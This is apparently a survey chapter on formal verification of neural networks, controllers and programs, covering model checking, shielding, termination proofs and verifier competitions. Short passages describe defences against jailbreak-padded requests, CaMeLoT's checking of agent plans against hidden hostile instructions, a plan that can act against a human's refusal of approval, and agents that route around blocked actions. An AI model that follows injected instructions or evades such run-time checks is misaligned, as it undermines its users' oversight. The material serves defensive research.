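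*Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, 2026) bounds the output of softmax attention. Softmax turns the tokens' scores into weights, and attention uses them to take a weighted average of the tokens' values. The verifier often knows only a range for each score. The average is smallest when tokens with values below some cut-off have their highest scores and the rest have their lowest, so the verifier can sort the tokens by value and try every cut-off. For 49 tokens, that means checking 50 candidates instead of all 2⁴⁹ combinations of highest and lowest scores.

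The method was tested on small image classifiers with one attention layer. For a model that distinguishes the digits 0 and 1, with changes of up to 0.03 of the brightness range, the method raised the share of correctly classified images with a proof from 20% to 78%. With all ten digits, the share rose only from 0.1% to 1.2%.

Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi prove that no sound method can get a better bound from the score ranges alone. The remaining slack comes partly from treating the scores as independent, as interval analysis does with *a* and *b*. Tightening the bound further therefore requires tracking how the scores depend on one another.

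### Large language models

Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi report that researchers offer other kinds of guarantee at the scale of large language models. One method, erase-and-check, protects a safety filter against harmful requests with distracting text added. It deletes parts of the prompt to make shorter versions, runs the filter on each, and rejects the prompt if the filter rejects any of them. If the added text is short enough, one version is the original request, so the method rejects the prompt whenever the filter would have rejected that request. This holds whatever network the filter uses, but it does not show that the filter detects harmful requests.

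Other methods sample prompts from a distribution and give a statistical guarantee about that distribution. Unlike the bounds in this section, these methods don't need the model's weights, but a rare prompt can still produce a bad answer. Monitors check each action while the system runs, much like the judge Melo and colleagues proposed.

*From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) suggests another way to verify language models, using weighted automata, which are finite-state machines whose steps carry numerical weights. If the automaton only approximates the transformer, a proof about the automaton applies to the transformer only when combined with a bound on the difference between the two.

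## Model checking: proving by exploring states

A bound on a network's output applies only to a single pass through the network. A cruise controller may keep every acceleration command within its permitted range and still cause a collision after fifty commands, so a proof about a closed loop has to cover how the system moves from state to state. A model checker takes a transition system and a specification, and searches for a run of the system that violates the specification. It returns a counterexample if it finds such a run, and a proof if it rules out all of them.

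### Temporal logic

Users write the specification in temporal logic, which Amir Pnueli proposed for programs in 1977. The most common version, linear temporal logic (LTL), combines statements about single states, such as "the lift is at floor 1", with four operators.

| Operator | Symbol | When a run satisfies it |
|---|---|---|
| Always *p* | G *p* | *p* is true in every state |
| Eventually *p* | F *p* | *p* is true in at least one state |
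| Next *p* | X *p* | *p* is true one step later |
| *p* until *q* | *p* U *q* | *q* is true in some state, and *p* is true in every state before it |

Formulas can be nested. For Merz's lift, G(call at floor 1 → F(lift stops at floor 1)) means that whenever someone calls the lift to floor 1, it eventually stops there. The order of the operators matters. GF(lift at floor 1) means that the lift keeps coming back to floor 1, while FG(lift at floor 1) means that it ends up there and never leaves.

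Another version, computation tree logic (CTL), adds A for "on every run from here" and E for "on some run from here". The formula AG EF(lift at floor 1) means that the lift can always get to floor 1, even if it never does.

### Searching every state

To check "always *p*", the simplest model checkers start from the initial states, follow every possible step and keep a list of the states they have visited. They stop when they reach a state where *p* is false, or when there are no new states to visit. To check "eventually *p*", they look for a cycle that a run can reach and repeat without *p* ever becoming true. Such a cycle is a finite description of an infinite run, so a model checker can refute a liveness property, which is impossible just by watching the system run.

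Suppose *x* starts at 0 and each step replaces it with *x* + 2 modulo 8, so 6 leads back to 0. The specification is that *x* is never 5. A search visits 0, 2, 4 and 6, then returns to 0 and stops, which proves that the specification holds at every step. The same search refutes "eventually *x* is 5", with the repeating cycle 0, 2, 4, 6 as the counterexample.

The difficulty is the number of states. A system of 20 parts with ten states each can have 10²⁰ states, and a computer that visited a billion per second would need more than 3,000 years to visit them all. This growth is called the state explosion. It already appeared in Merz's lift, where each extra floor multiplied the number of states by more than five.

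### Bounded model checking

Bounded model checking looks only for violations within *k* steps, and leaves the search to a logic solver. For *k* = 2, the solver receives the formula

*x*₀ = 0, and *x*₁ = *x*₀ + 2 mod 8, and *x*₂ = *x*₁ + 2 mod 8, and (*x*₀ = 5 or *x*₁ = 5 or *x*₂ = 5).

*Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods* (Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues, 2025) gives the general form of the formula, which consists of the initial condition, *k* copies of the step and the negation of the property. Any solution is a counterexample. The formula here has no solution, so *x* is not 5 at the start or after one or two steps.

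One formula can cover an enormous number of runs, which makes the method good at finding errors. But it would miss a violation that first occurs at step *k* + 1. Finding no violation within *k* steps proves the property for runs of any length only if someone also shows that *k* steps are enough to reach every reachable state. Three steps are enough in the example, but this is usually hard to establish for a large system.

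### k-induction

Plain induction avoids the limit on steps, but it fails here. Like the floor condition for the lift, "*x* is not 5" is an invariant but is not inductive. The value 3 satisfies the condition and leads to 5, although no run reaches 3.

The method called *k*-induction assumes more. Its base case uses bounded model checking to show that the property holds in the first *k* states of every run. Its inductive step shows that after any *k* consecutive states with the property, the next state has it too. Going backwards from 5, the previous values are 3, 1, 7 and then 5 again, so the inductive step goes as follows:

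- For *k* = 1, it fails because 3 leads to 5.
- For *k* = 2, it fails because of the sequence 1, 3, 5.
- For *k* = 3, it fails because of 7, 1, 3, 5.
- For *k* = 4, it succeeds. The only four states that lead to 5 are 5, 7, 1, 3, and they already include a 5.

The base case for *k* = 4 checks 0, 2, 4 and 6, which completes the proof for all time.

This argument would fail if *x* could also stay the same at any step, because the sequence 3, 3, 3, …, 3, 5 would be a counterexample to the inductive step for every *k*. The usual remedy is to consider only sequences in which no state repeats. *k*-induction then eventually proves every true safety property of a finite system, though the *k* it needs may be impractically large.

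A good invariant often works better. For example, "*x* is even" holds at the start, and adding 2 modulo 8 keeps *x* even. Since 5 is odd, plain induction with this invariant proves that *x* is never 5.

### Abstraction refinement

Counterexample-guided abstraction refinement starts with a crude model of the program and adds detail only when a false alarm shows it is needed. Suppose the first model records only whether *x* is 5. Because the program takes 3 to 5, the model has a step from "not 5" to "5", and the checker returns that step as a counterexample. The method then tries to replay the step in the real program, which goes from 0 to 2 instead. The alarm was false, so the model needs a fact that distinguishes 0 from 3.

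If the method chooses "*x* is even", the new model has no step from the even numbers to 5, and the proof is finished. If it chooses "*x* is 3", the next false alarm starts from 1 and the one after that from 7, so the method needs three refinements instead of one. Every model the method builds over-approximates the program, so a safety proof about any of them also holds for the program. For programs with infinitely many states, the refinements may never end.

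| Method | What a success proves | Result for "*x* is never 5" |
|---|---|---|
| Search of all reachable states | The property holds for all time | Proved after four states |
| Bounded model checking | The property holds for *k* steps | No violation, whatever *k* is |
| *k*-induction | The property holds for all time | Proved at *k* = 4 |
| Induction with the invariant "*x* is even" | The property holds for all time | Proved at once |
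| Abstraction refinement | The property holds for all time | Proved after one to three refinements |

Software verifiers apply these methods to ordinary code. Beyer and Strejček (2026), in *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB (Report on SV-COMP 2026)*, tested 61 verifiers on 36,402 tasks with C programs.

### Neural controllers in a closed loop

*Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) applied bounded model checking and *k*-induction to networks trained by reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards which actions to take. To check *k* steps, the verifier joins *k* copies of the network end to end, with a description of the environment between them. Checking ten steps of a network with 100 ReLUs therefore involves 1,000 ReLUs. The inductive step needs one more copy, as *Reinfier and Reintrainer* (2024) describes.

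Using an invariant avoids the copies. The 2021 work looked for one in the form of a boundary that divides the states into two groups with no step between them. If the initial states are on one side and the bad states are on the other, the system is always safe. For Aurora, a network that controls how fast a computer sends data, the method moved a candidate boundary back and forth, calling a network verifier each time.

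Vehicles add another difficulty, because their positions and speeds vary continuously. Verifiers therefore follow sets of states instead of individual ones. They start with a range for each quantity, bound the network's output over those ranges, use the equations of motion to bound the vehicle's position and speed at the next control step, and repeat. This combines the over-approximation of abstract interpretation with the step limit of bounded model checking.

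*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes a friendly competition in which four such tools attempted 12 problems. In one problem, a car whose cruise controller is a neural network follows another car at about 30 metres per second, 79 to 100 metres behind. The network has five layers of 20 neurons and sets the car's acceleration every 0.1 seconds. The lead car suddenly brakes, and the specification requires a gap of at least 10 metres plus the distance the following car travels in 1.4 seconds, or about 52 metres at the initial speed. All four tools proved that the gap stays large enough for five seconds, and each took at most 3.2 seconds.

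The proof covers every starting position and speed in the given ranges, but only one way of braking and only 50 decisions by the network. A longer horizon is harder because the over-approximation widens with each step. (Bournez and colleagues proved that the general question is undecidable with exact arithmetic and no limit on the steps.) In one problem, a controller must balance a pole on a cart, making 50 decisions per second for ten seconds. The only proof came from the tool CORA, after each range of starting values was shrunk to 40% of its width.

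No tool solved a problem in which a spacecraft must obey a speed limit for 40 seconds while docking. The limit depends on the distance to the other spacecraft, and Sasaki and colleagues blame this non-linear condition for the difficulty. Simulations suggest that the controller is safe, but JuliaReach could prove it only for a range of starting speeds half as wide.

The way a controller is trained can make it easier to verify, as it can for image classifiers. When the task was to steer a robot around an obstacle, CORA took 412 seconds to verify a controller with ordinary training and 2.3 seconds to verify one trained on whole sets of inputs. All the controllers in the competition were small, with at most 1,000 neurons.

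### The same controller in two environments

Two of the competition's problems show how much a verdict can depend on the model of the environment. In one, a neural network controller must bring a pendulum close to upright within half a second and keep it there for another half second. Three tools assumed that the network updates its command every 0.05 seconds and proved that the controller succeeds. The fourth, immrax, assumed continuous updates and found a starting point from which the pendulum arrives too late. Both verdicts can be correct, because they concern different systems. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) reported a disparity on the same problem a year earlier. An engineer using the proof has to find out which assumption fits the real controller.

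The other problem concerns VerticalCAS, a set of networks that advise a pilot to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. A pilot can follow most of the advice with any of several accelerations. CORA and another tool, CROWN-Reach, proved that an aircraft initially descending at 22.5 feet per second avoids a near-collision for ten seconds if the pilot always chooses the middle acceleration. The same tools found a near-collision if the pilot always chooses the acceleration that brings the two aircraft closer together. The specification requires safety for every permitted choice, so this counterexample refutes it.

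### Policies as probabilistic models

When the environment is partly random, it is often unrealistic to require that a failure never happen. A Markov decision process is a transition system in which each action leads to possible next states with known probabilities. A policy chooses the action in each state. Once the policy is fixed, the only uncertainty left is in the random transitions, and the model becomes a Markov chain.

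A probabilistic model checker computes the chance that a run of this chain satisfies a formula. Suppose a robot has an 80% chance of reaching its goal on each attempt, a 5% chance of colliding, and a 15% chance of staying where it is and trying again. The probability *p* of reaching the goal without a collision then satisfies *p* = 0.8 + 0.15*p*, so *p* is about 0.94. This covers runs of any length, whereas a simulation would only give an estimate. *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026) explains how to use Storm, a model checker that does such calculations for much larger systems.

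Gross (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking*, used Storm to check small policy networks whose weights came directly from a language model, without training. Such a network can encode exact rules. For example, if *f* is a whole number, ReLU(*f* − 3) − ReLU(*f* − 4) is 1 when *f* is at least 4 and 0 otherwise. Two language models wrote policies for three tasks, and in all 18 runs the first network achieved the highest probability of success possible for any policy, though this maximum was only 0.822 for the task on a grid of slippery ice.

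With a harder requirement, model checking caught a failure that counting optimal actions would have missed. A taxi had to complete two jobs and, until then, never carry a passenger with less than 4 units of fuel. One network met this requirement with probability 1, although it chose an optimal action in only 37.9% of the states. The language model then edited the weights to correct the other choices. The share of optimal actions rose to 98.4%, but the probability of meeting the requirement fell to 0. This can happen because bad choices do no harm in states the taxi never visits, but a single one on its route can be enough to fail. After Storm reported the failure, the language model repaired the network in one round.

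Gross also took six networks that completed two jobs with certainty and tested them on three jobs. Four succeeded with certainty, and two always failed. The original proofs were correct but covered only the first two jobs. The largest of these models had only 16,496 states.

A language model can also be the policy itself. *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) presents a tool that describes a state in a prompt, reads the chosen action from the reply, and repeats this for each state that could come next. The tool treats the language model as a black box, so the size of its network doesn't matter for the proof. But every state requires a reply, and one small reasoning model took more than four hours to go through 17 states. The language model must also give the same reply whenever it receives the same prompt, and have no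 memory of earlier states. The second requirement excludes most agents, which keep a history of their messages.

On the slippery ice, four of the five small open models they tested fell into the water with probability 0.96 or more, compared with 0.18 for a policy trained by reinforcement learning. The fifth never fell in, but it could reach only four states, too few to get to the goal.

### Plans written by language models

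An agent's full behaviour is hard to model, but some agents write a plan before they act, and the plan is a short program. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) builds on CaMeL, a Google DeepMind system that protects agents from hostile instructions hidden in the text they read. In CaMeL, a language model writes the plan in a restricted form of Python. CaMeLoT translates the plan into a transition system and checks it with the model checker nuXmv before the agent uses any tool.

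One example plan uses a second language model to find Bob's email address in the messages of a chat channel, then sends a message to that address. The specification is AG(send message → recipient trusted). The checker returns a counterexample, because the address comes from text that anyone in the channel could have written. CaMeLoT then describes the counterexample to the language model and prompts it for a better plan.

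The translation keeps the order of the tool calls and where each value came from, but drops most of the values. A loop becomes a free choice between repeating and moving on. The model can therefore include runs that the plan would never produce, and the checker may reject a safe plan because of them. A loop in the model can also run forever, so proving that a plan eventually finishes requires a separate assumption that its loops end.

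CaMeLoT could express 22 of 28 existing CaMeL security rules. The other six depend on facts that are only available when the plan runs, such as who can read a file. Nikolaou and colleagues also wrote seven rules for an agent that responds to security alerts, choosing rules that CaMeL cannot express well, and made one unsafe plan to violate each rule. CaMeLoT caught all seven plans, while a simplified version of CaMeL, which checks one tool call at a time, caught one. Because of how the rules were chosen, the comparison shows what temporal logic adds but not how often real plans contain such errors.

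One of the rules is described as "human approval before strong action", but its formula only requires the plan to have already called the tool that requests approval. The example safe plan requests approval and then disconnects a computer from the network without checking the reply. Unless the tool stops the plan when a human refuses the request, the plan can satisfy the formula and still act against the human's decision.

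Ramani and colleagues had a language model turn plans in ordinary English into both a transition system and an LTL formula. With GPT-5, 6.9% of the results were unusable, and the verdicts on the rest were 95.9% accurate. GPT-5 was 99.6% accurate when it judged the plans directly. The model checker worked correctly, but some of the transition systems that passed the check did not match the intention of the plan, so the proofs did not apply to the intended plan. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) cites a benchmark on which only 24.8% to 34.2% of language models' translations into a formal planning language had the right meaning. CaMeLoT avoids part of this problem because an ordinary program, not a language model, translates the plan.

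### Shielding

A proof about one policy no longer applies once further training changes that policy. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) proposed a mechanism that works for any policy, including one that is still learning. The developer uses a model of the environment to work out which actions are safe in each state, and a component called a shield blocks the others at run time.

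*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* explains the calculation with a delivery drone on a grid, where wind can push the drone off course. The algorithm first marks the cells in which the drone has hit a building. It then marks every cell from which the wind could force the drone into a marked cell, whatever the drone does. In one cell, for example, the drone might hit a building whether it goes north or east. The algorithm repeats this second step until it finds no more cells to mark. From every unmarked cell, at least one action is certain to lead to another unmarked cell, and the shield allows only such actions. The shield therefore enforces the inductive invariant that the drone is in an unmarked cell.

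A shield can leave out anything that doesn't affect safety, such as the drone's destination. Current methods can handle models with billions of states. A shield can give the policy a list of safe actions to choose from, or replace an unsafe action after the policy chooses it.

If no action is completely safe, the shield can allow actions whose risk doesn't exceed a threshold. A common version calculates the total risk of an action by assuming that the policy takes the safest actions from then on, but the policy may take another risk at the next step. If each risky action has a 10% chance of causing a crash and the threshold is 10%, four in a row have a 34% chance of causing one. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings et al., 2026) avoids this by giving the policy a risk budget for the whole run. In some states, every action may exceed the threshold.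 The shields in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) then allow the least dangerous actions, which is sensible but no longer meets the threshold.

Blocking unsafe actions also doesn't ensure that the agent completes its task. Dantas and colleagues describe a study in which a run-time check blocked 94% of unsafe actions by agents handling customer transactions. In most settings, the agents still completed fewer than 5% of tasks both correctly and safely, because they found other unsafe ways to proceed.

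These guarantees all hold only if the model of the environment is right. For a video game, the developer can use the game itself as the model. Giacobbe, Hasanbeig and colleagues wrote 42 safety properties for 31 Atari games and found that the best available agents violated most of them. They made the agents safer by adding a shield that ran the game's emulator a limited number of steps ahead to check for danger.

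Outside games, developers usually have to estimate the probabilities from data. An action that causes a crash 3% of the time has about a 5% chance of causing none in 100 trials, in which case a shield based on those trials would treat it as harmless. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues showed in experiments that shields built on single estimates can violate the safety requirement. Their method instead computes a range for each probability that contains the true value with high confidence, and the shield assumes the worst values in those ranges. With more data, the ranges narrow and the shield permits more actions. The ranges account for the limited number of trials, but not for changes in the environment. If the wind becomes stronger after the trials, the true probabilities may lie outside the ranges.

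## Proving that one particular program terminates

Proving that a program eventually stops, or that a drone eventually delivers its parcel, requires a ranking function instead of an invariant. A shield that keeps the drone away from buildings forever does not guarantee delivery. No algorithm can decide termination for every program, but a proof about one program can use facts specific to that program, such as a number that decreases in every iteration of its loop.

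### Ranking functions

An order is well-founded if no sequence of values can decrease forever. The natural numbers are well-founded, because a sequence that starts at 7 can decrease at most seven times. The integers are not well-founded, because the sequence 0, −1, −2, … decreases forever, and neither are the positive fractions, because 1, ½, ¼, … does too. A ranking function gives each state of a program a value from a well-founded order, and this value decreases at every step. If a program has a ranking function, all its runs are finite.

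*Proving Programs Terminate using Well Orderings, Ramsey Theory, and Matrices* (Gasarch, 2011) describes a loop that runs as long as three integers are all positive. In each round, the user picks one integer to go up by 1, and the other two go down by 1. Any single integer may rise for a while, but the sum falls by 1 every round. If the integers start at 10, 20 and 30, the loop ends within 60 rounds, whatever the user picks.

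As with inductive invariants, finding a ranking function is harder than checking one. Every deterministic program that terminates has a ranking function, the number of steps it still has to run. This doesn't help prove that the Collatz loop terminates, because nobody has proved that the number is always finite.

### A loop that always ends but has no time limit

Suppose a loop runs while *x* and *y* are both positive. Each round either lowers *y* by 1, or lowers *x* by 1 and resets *y* to any natural number. An agent that may replace its plan a limited number of times behaves like this if *x* is the number of replacements left and *y* is the number of steps left in the current plan. Replacing the plan can set *y* to any natural number because a new plan can have any length.

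Neither *x* nor *y* falls in every round, and a reset can make their sum much larger. But the pair (*x*, *y*) falls in every round if we compare pairs in lexicographic order, the order of words in a dictionary. The pair with the larger *x* is larger, and *y* matters only if the two values of *x* are equal, so (2, 1,000,000) is below (3, 1). A round that lowers *y* without changing *x* therefore lowers the pair, and so does a round that lowers *x*, however large the new *y* is.

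This order is well-founded. In an infinite descending sequence, *x* could decrease only finitely many times. After its last decrease, *y* would have to decrease at every step forever, which is impossible for a natural number. The loop therefore always ends.

But nobody can compute the number of rounds from the starting values. From (2, 1), the loop can move to (1, *N*) for any natural number *N*, and then lower *y* another *N* times. This also shows that the loop has no ranking function whose values are natural numbers, because the function's value at (2, 1) would limit the number of rounds from there.

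If linear inequalities over the rational numbers describe a loop, an algorithm can find a linear ranking function, if one exists, in polynomial time, as Ben-Amram explains in *Ranking Functions for Linear-Constraint Loops*. Many terminating loops have no linear ranking function. Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Ranking Function Generation with LLMs for Termination*. While *x* is positive, the loop subtracts *y* from *x* and then adds 1 to *y*. If *y* starts at −100, *x* grows for the first 100 rounds. The proof therefore has two phases. First −*y* falls until it is negative, and from then on *x* falls.

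### Terminator and the Windows drivers

Large programs contain many loops, and it is difficult to find one ranking function that covers them all. *Termination Proofs for Systems Code* (Cook, Podelski and Rybalchenko, 2006) presented Terminator, a tool that collects several simple ranking functions without having to work out how they combine.

For the loop with *x* and *y*, the functions are *x* and *y*. Between any two visits to the top of the loop, at least one of them decreases. If there was a reset in between, *x* decreases; otherwise *y* does. A claim like this, about every pair of an earlier and a later state, is called a transition invariant.

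Checking single rounds is not enough. A program that alternates between (1, 2) and (2, 1) lowers one of the numbers in every round but never ends. The claim about all pairs is false for this program, because neither number has fallen after two rounds.

If the claim is true, termination follows from Ramsey's theorem. Suppose the loop ran forever. We can label each pair of visits "*x*" if *x* was smaller at the later visit, and "*y*" otherwise. The theorem guarantees an infinite set of visits in which every pair has the same label. Along those visits, one variable would fall forever while staying positive, which is impossible.

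Terminator begins with an empty list of ranking functions and looks for a cycle in the program during which no function on the list falls. It finds a ranking function for that one cycle, adds it to the list and looks again. To search for cycles, it adds code that saves the variables' values at an arbitrary moment and asserts, at later visits, that some function on the list has fallen since. Checking whether the assertion can fail is a safety problem, so an ordinary safety checker can do it. Hurd, in *Proof Pearl*, later proved in higher-order logic that if this analysis succeeds, the program terminates.

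Cook and colleagues tried Terminator on 23 Windows device drivers with up to 35,000 lines of code. Windows calls a routine in the driver and expects it to return, so an endless loop can leave a device unresponsive. Microsoft's developers confirmed eight of the bugs Terminator reported. Another 65 reports were false alarms, most of them about loops that walk through linked lists, whose length Terminator could not measure. Seven drivers passed without a warning. The analysis took 5 seconds for the quickest driver and 44 hours for the slowest.

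One of the real bugs was in a loop that reads from a serial port until a buffer is full. The loop requests one byte at a time from another driver and adds the number of bytes received to a counter. If the other driver reports success but delivers zero bytes, the counter doesn't increase, and the loop can run forever.

### Proving that a program never stops

Failing to find a ranking function doesn't prove that a program can run forever. To prove that, a tool looks for a recurrence set, which is a set of states that includes an initial state and in which every state has a step to a state in the set. A run that enters the set can therefore stay in it forever.

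Many of Microsoft's Zune music players froze on 31 December 2008 because of a loop with a recurrence set of just one state. The loop converted a count of days into a year, and ran as long as the count was above 365. In a leap year it subtracted 366 days, but only if the count was above 366. That day the count was 366, so the loop kept repeating without changing anything. Recurrence sets can also be infinite. For example, the positive integers form a recurrence set for a loop that adds 1 to *x* as long as *x* is positive, even though the loop never returns to an earlier state.

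*Proving non-termination* describes TNT, a prover that lists candidate runs, each made up of a path into a cycle and the cycle itself, then tries to prove that the cycle can repeat forever. *Proving Nontermination via Safety* (2014) instead restricts the program's choices. For example, if a loop ends when the user enters 0, we can fix the input at 1 and prove that the program never reaches the exit, which is a safety property. We can ignore the other inputs because one endless run is enough to prove non-termination, whereas a termination proof has to cover every input.

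In *Non-termination Proving at Scale*, Raad, Vanegue and O'Hearn write that non-termination provers had little practical impact because researchers had applied them only to small, self-contained programs. The paper develops a theory for analysing a large program piece by piece. *Non-Termination Proving* (2025) presents Pulse∞, a tool aimed at more than 100 million lines of code. Both kinds of search have so far failed on some programs, such as the Collatz loop.

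### Neural networks as ranking functions

A checker doesn't need to know where a ranking function came from, so the function can come from machine learning. Giacobbe, Kroening and Parsert (2021), in *Neural Termination Analysis*, use a small neural network as the function itself. One of their examples adds 1 to *x* as long as *x* < *y* or *x* < *z*. No linear function works for this loop, but a network with two ReLUs does:

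*f* = ReLU(*y* − *x*) + ReLU(*z* − *x*).

In each round, at least one of the two terms is positive and falls by 1, and the other falls or stays at 0.

To find such a network, their tool νTerm runs the program on random inputs and records the variables at the top of the loop. It trains the network on pairs of consecutive records. The penalty for each pair is max(*f*(after) − *f*(before) + δ, 0), which is zero only if the output falls by at least δ. The network's design prevents negative outputs, so the output cannot keep falling by δ forever. The Z3 solver checks that the output falls in every possible round, not only in the sampled ones. If the check fails, νTerm returns "unknown".

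They compared νTerm with three other tools, allowing 60 seconds per program. The programs had at most two nested loops and no function calls.

| Tool | Proved, of 110 standard programs | Proved, of 14 new programs |
|---|---|---|
| νTerm (average of five runs) | 84.2 | 13 |
| AProVE | 98 | 3 |
| Ultimate | 95 | 1 |
| DynamiTe | 77 | 7 |

Giacobbe and colleagues wrote the 14 new programs to show features that the older tools handle poorly, such as conditions with "or" and products of variables. On the standard programs, νTerm was clearly behind the two best tools, though its networks had only seven neurons. The comparison suggests that the method is useful alongside those tools but does not replace them.

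The failures occur because the network learns from example runs. The loop "while *x* > 0, replace *x* with −2*x* + 10" runs more than once only if *x* starts at 1, 2, 3 or 4, so random runs provide very little data. In another program, *i* and *j* are equal at the start of each iteration, so the network may learn 100 − *j* even though 100 − *i* would be easier to prove. The solver also checks states where *i* and *j* differ, which no run reaches, unless it is given the invariant *i* = *j*.

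Li and colleagues use a language model to propose the ranking function. In their system, RAINFALL, the model adds code to a C program to record the function's value before and after each loop iteration and assert that it decreases. In their worked example, the model also replaces *x* − *y* with *x* − 1 in the original code, which makes *x* a valid ranking function for the wrong loop. RAINFALL therefore first checks that the original code is intact and the assertions are complete. A safety verifier then tries to prove the assertions, and any counterexample goes into the next prompt.

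RAINFALL, using the model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, proved termination for 333 of 358 programs. PROTON 2.1, which won the termination category of the 2026 software verification competition, proved it for 311. Each program had a single loop. The proofs ignore integer overflow, so a separate check has to rule it out.

### From termination to temporal logic

Many systems are supposed to run forever, so they need to keep responding. *Neural Model Checking* (Giacobbe, Kroening and colleagues, 2024) extended neural ranking functions to hardware designs with specifications in linear temporal logic. The method runs an automaton alongside the design. Some of the automaton's states are warning states, and a run violates the specification only if the automaton can visit them infinitely often. The ranking function must never rise, and it must fall whenever the system leaves a warning state. Every run therefore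 visits warning states only finitely often, so none violates the specification.

A counter *c* starts at 0 and goes up by 1 every clock cycle. Signal *a* is on while *c* is below 60, signal *b* is on when *c* is 60, and the specification is *a* U *b*. The automaton is in a warning state while it waits for *b*, and during that time the value 61 − *c* falls from 61 to 1. After *b* comes on, the value can stay at 0.

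If the automaton were still waiting when *c* was 61, both signals would be off and the specification would fail. No run reaches that state, but proving this requires an invariant, which the 2024 method could not learn. *Let a Neural Network Be Your Invariant* (Giacobbe, Kroening and colleagues, 2025) describes a successor that gets both the invariant and the ranking function from one network. A state belongs to the invariant if the network's output is at most some threshold, and within the invariant the same output serves as the ranking function.

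They compared the new method with the older one and three conventional model checkers, with a limit of five hours per task.

| Specification | Tasks | Neural, 2025 | Neural, 2024 | nuXmv | rIC3 | ABC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety only | 206 | 190 | Not applicable | 206 | 196 | 206 |
| Liveness only | 219 | 192 | 172 | 180 | 110 | 78 |
| Both | 209 | 172 | Not applicable | 154 | 129 | 96 |

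The neural method does best where a proof needs a ranking function. It has no advantage over conventional tools on safety properties, where those tools have had decades of improvement. The tasks are variations on 11 textbook designs, so results on industrial chips could be quite different. The network seems necessary, because the share of tasks solved fell from 87% to 48% when the researchers allowed only linear functions.

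Similar methods exist for vehicles and other systems that change continuously. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (2025) describes how to train a network as a barrier certificate, which separates the states a system can reach from the dangerous ones, or as a Lyapunov function, whose value falls as the system approaches its target. A solver again checks the result and returns counterexamples for further training. *Vector Certificates for ω-regular Specifications* (2026) replaces one complicated function with several simpler ones, much as Terminator did, and finds that this can reduce computation time.

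### Replacing "eventually" with a deadline

Another way to prove that something happens is to set a deadline, which turns a liveness property into a safety property, as in Lamport's example of a program that stops within a billion years. Proving that the lift answers every call within 100 steps is also more useful to a passenger than proving that it will come eventually. To do this, a verifier can add a counter for how many steps each call has waited and prove the invariant that the counter never passes 100.

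Requiring an answer within *k* steps is stronger than requiring one eventually. Such a deadline is easy to confuse with the step limit in bounded model checking, which weakens a claim such as "no collision ever" to "no collision within *k* steps".

The claim is stronger, so some correct systems don't satisfy it. The loop with *x* and *y* always ends, but for any deadline, some run takes longer. On a real computer *y* has a largest value, which limits the number of rounds, but that limit may be too large to be useful. If *y* is an unsigned 32-bit number, the loop can run for 2³² rounds from (2, 1), or about 136 years at one round per second.

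The same reasoning applies to any system with finitely many states. If every run reaches its goal, it does so in fewer steps than there are states, because a longer run would repeat a state before the goal and could repeat that cycle forever. This argument fails when the proof relies on fairness. Merz assumed that the lift's controller never freezes forever, which still allows it to freeze for a year. Proving a deadline requires a stronger assumption, for example that the controller acts at least once every ten steps, and an engineer must then ensure that the real controller does this.

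Turning liveness into safety does not always require a deadline. Terminator's assertion checks only that some function has decreased, not how long the program will take. *Avoiding the Shoals* describes rlive, a model checker that uses a chain of safety checks to prove that an unwanted condition cannot recur forever. These proofs work even when nobody can name a suitable *k*, but they give the user no estimate of the wait.

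## Controlled tests of verifiers and of AI-written proofs

Researchers hold competitions that give every verifier the same problems and time limits to find out how often verifiers reach a definite answer. They have also begun to test language models, which can judge programs or write them together with proofs.

### Neural networks

VNN-COMP is a yearly competition for neural network verifiers. Each problem consists of a network, a specification and a time limit, which averaged about 140 seconds in 2026. To solve a problem, a tool must prove the specification or refute it with a counterexample. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that α,β-CROWN won in July 2026. It solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the regular track (94%), proving 1,982 specifications and refuting 1,182.

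A tool gets 10 points for a correct answer, loses 150 for a wrong one, and gets none for "unknown". The problems are divided into 24 sets of related problems, called benchmarks. The organisers rescale the points so that the best tool on each benchmark gets 100, so the highest possible total is 2,400.

| Tool | Score | Problems solved | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 94% | 1 |
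| Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 92% | 0 |
| PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 79% | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 78% | 94 |
| NNV | 1,149.5 | 59% | 0 |
| SuperSimple | 665.3 | 46% | 14 |

Developers at Stony Brook University wrote the newcomer Vibecheck in two months with the coding agent Claude Code, mostly using the model Claude Opus 4.8. SuperSimple is a deliberately basic tool that looks for counterexamples with an attack algorithm and for proofs with linear relaxation. It solved almost half of the problems without branch and bound, which splits a problem into cases.

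*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes the previous year's competition, which had 16 regular and 9 extended benchmarks. α,β-CROWN also won that year, ahead of NeuralSAT and PyRAT. The scoring was the same, but we can't tell from the two years' scores how much the tools improved, because the benchmarks changed and each tool's score depends on how well the best tool did.

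### Network size and choice of problems

The 94% also depends on the mix of problems. Almost a third come from the safeNLP benchmark, whose networks have only about 4,000 parameters. α,β-CROWN solved all the safeNLP problems but did less well on some other benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Parameters per network | Problems | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| safeNLP (sentences) | 4,000 | 1,080 | 100% |
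| ACAS Xu (aircraft collision avoidance) | 13,000 | 186 | 100% |
| VGGNet16 (photographs) | 138 million | 18 | 100% |
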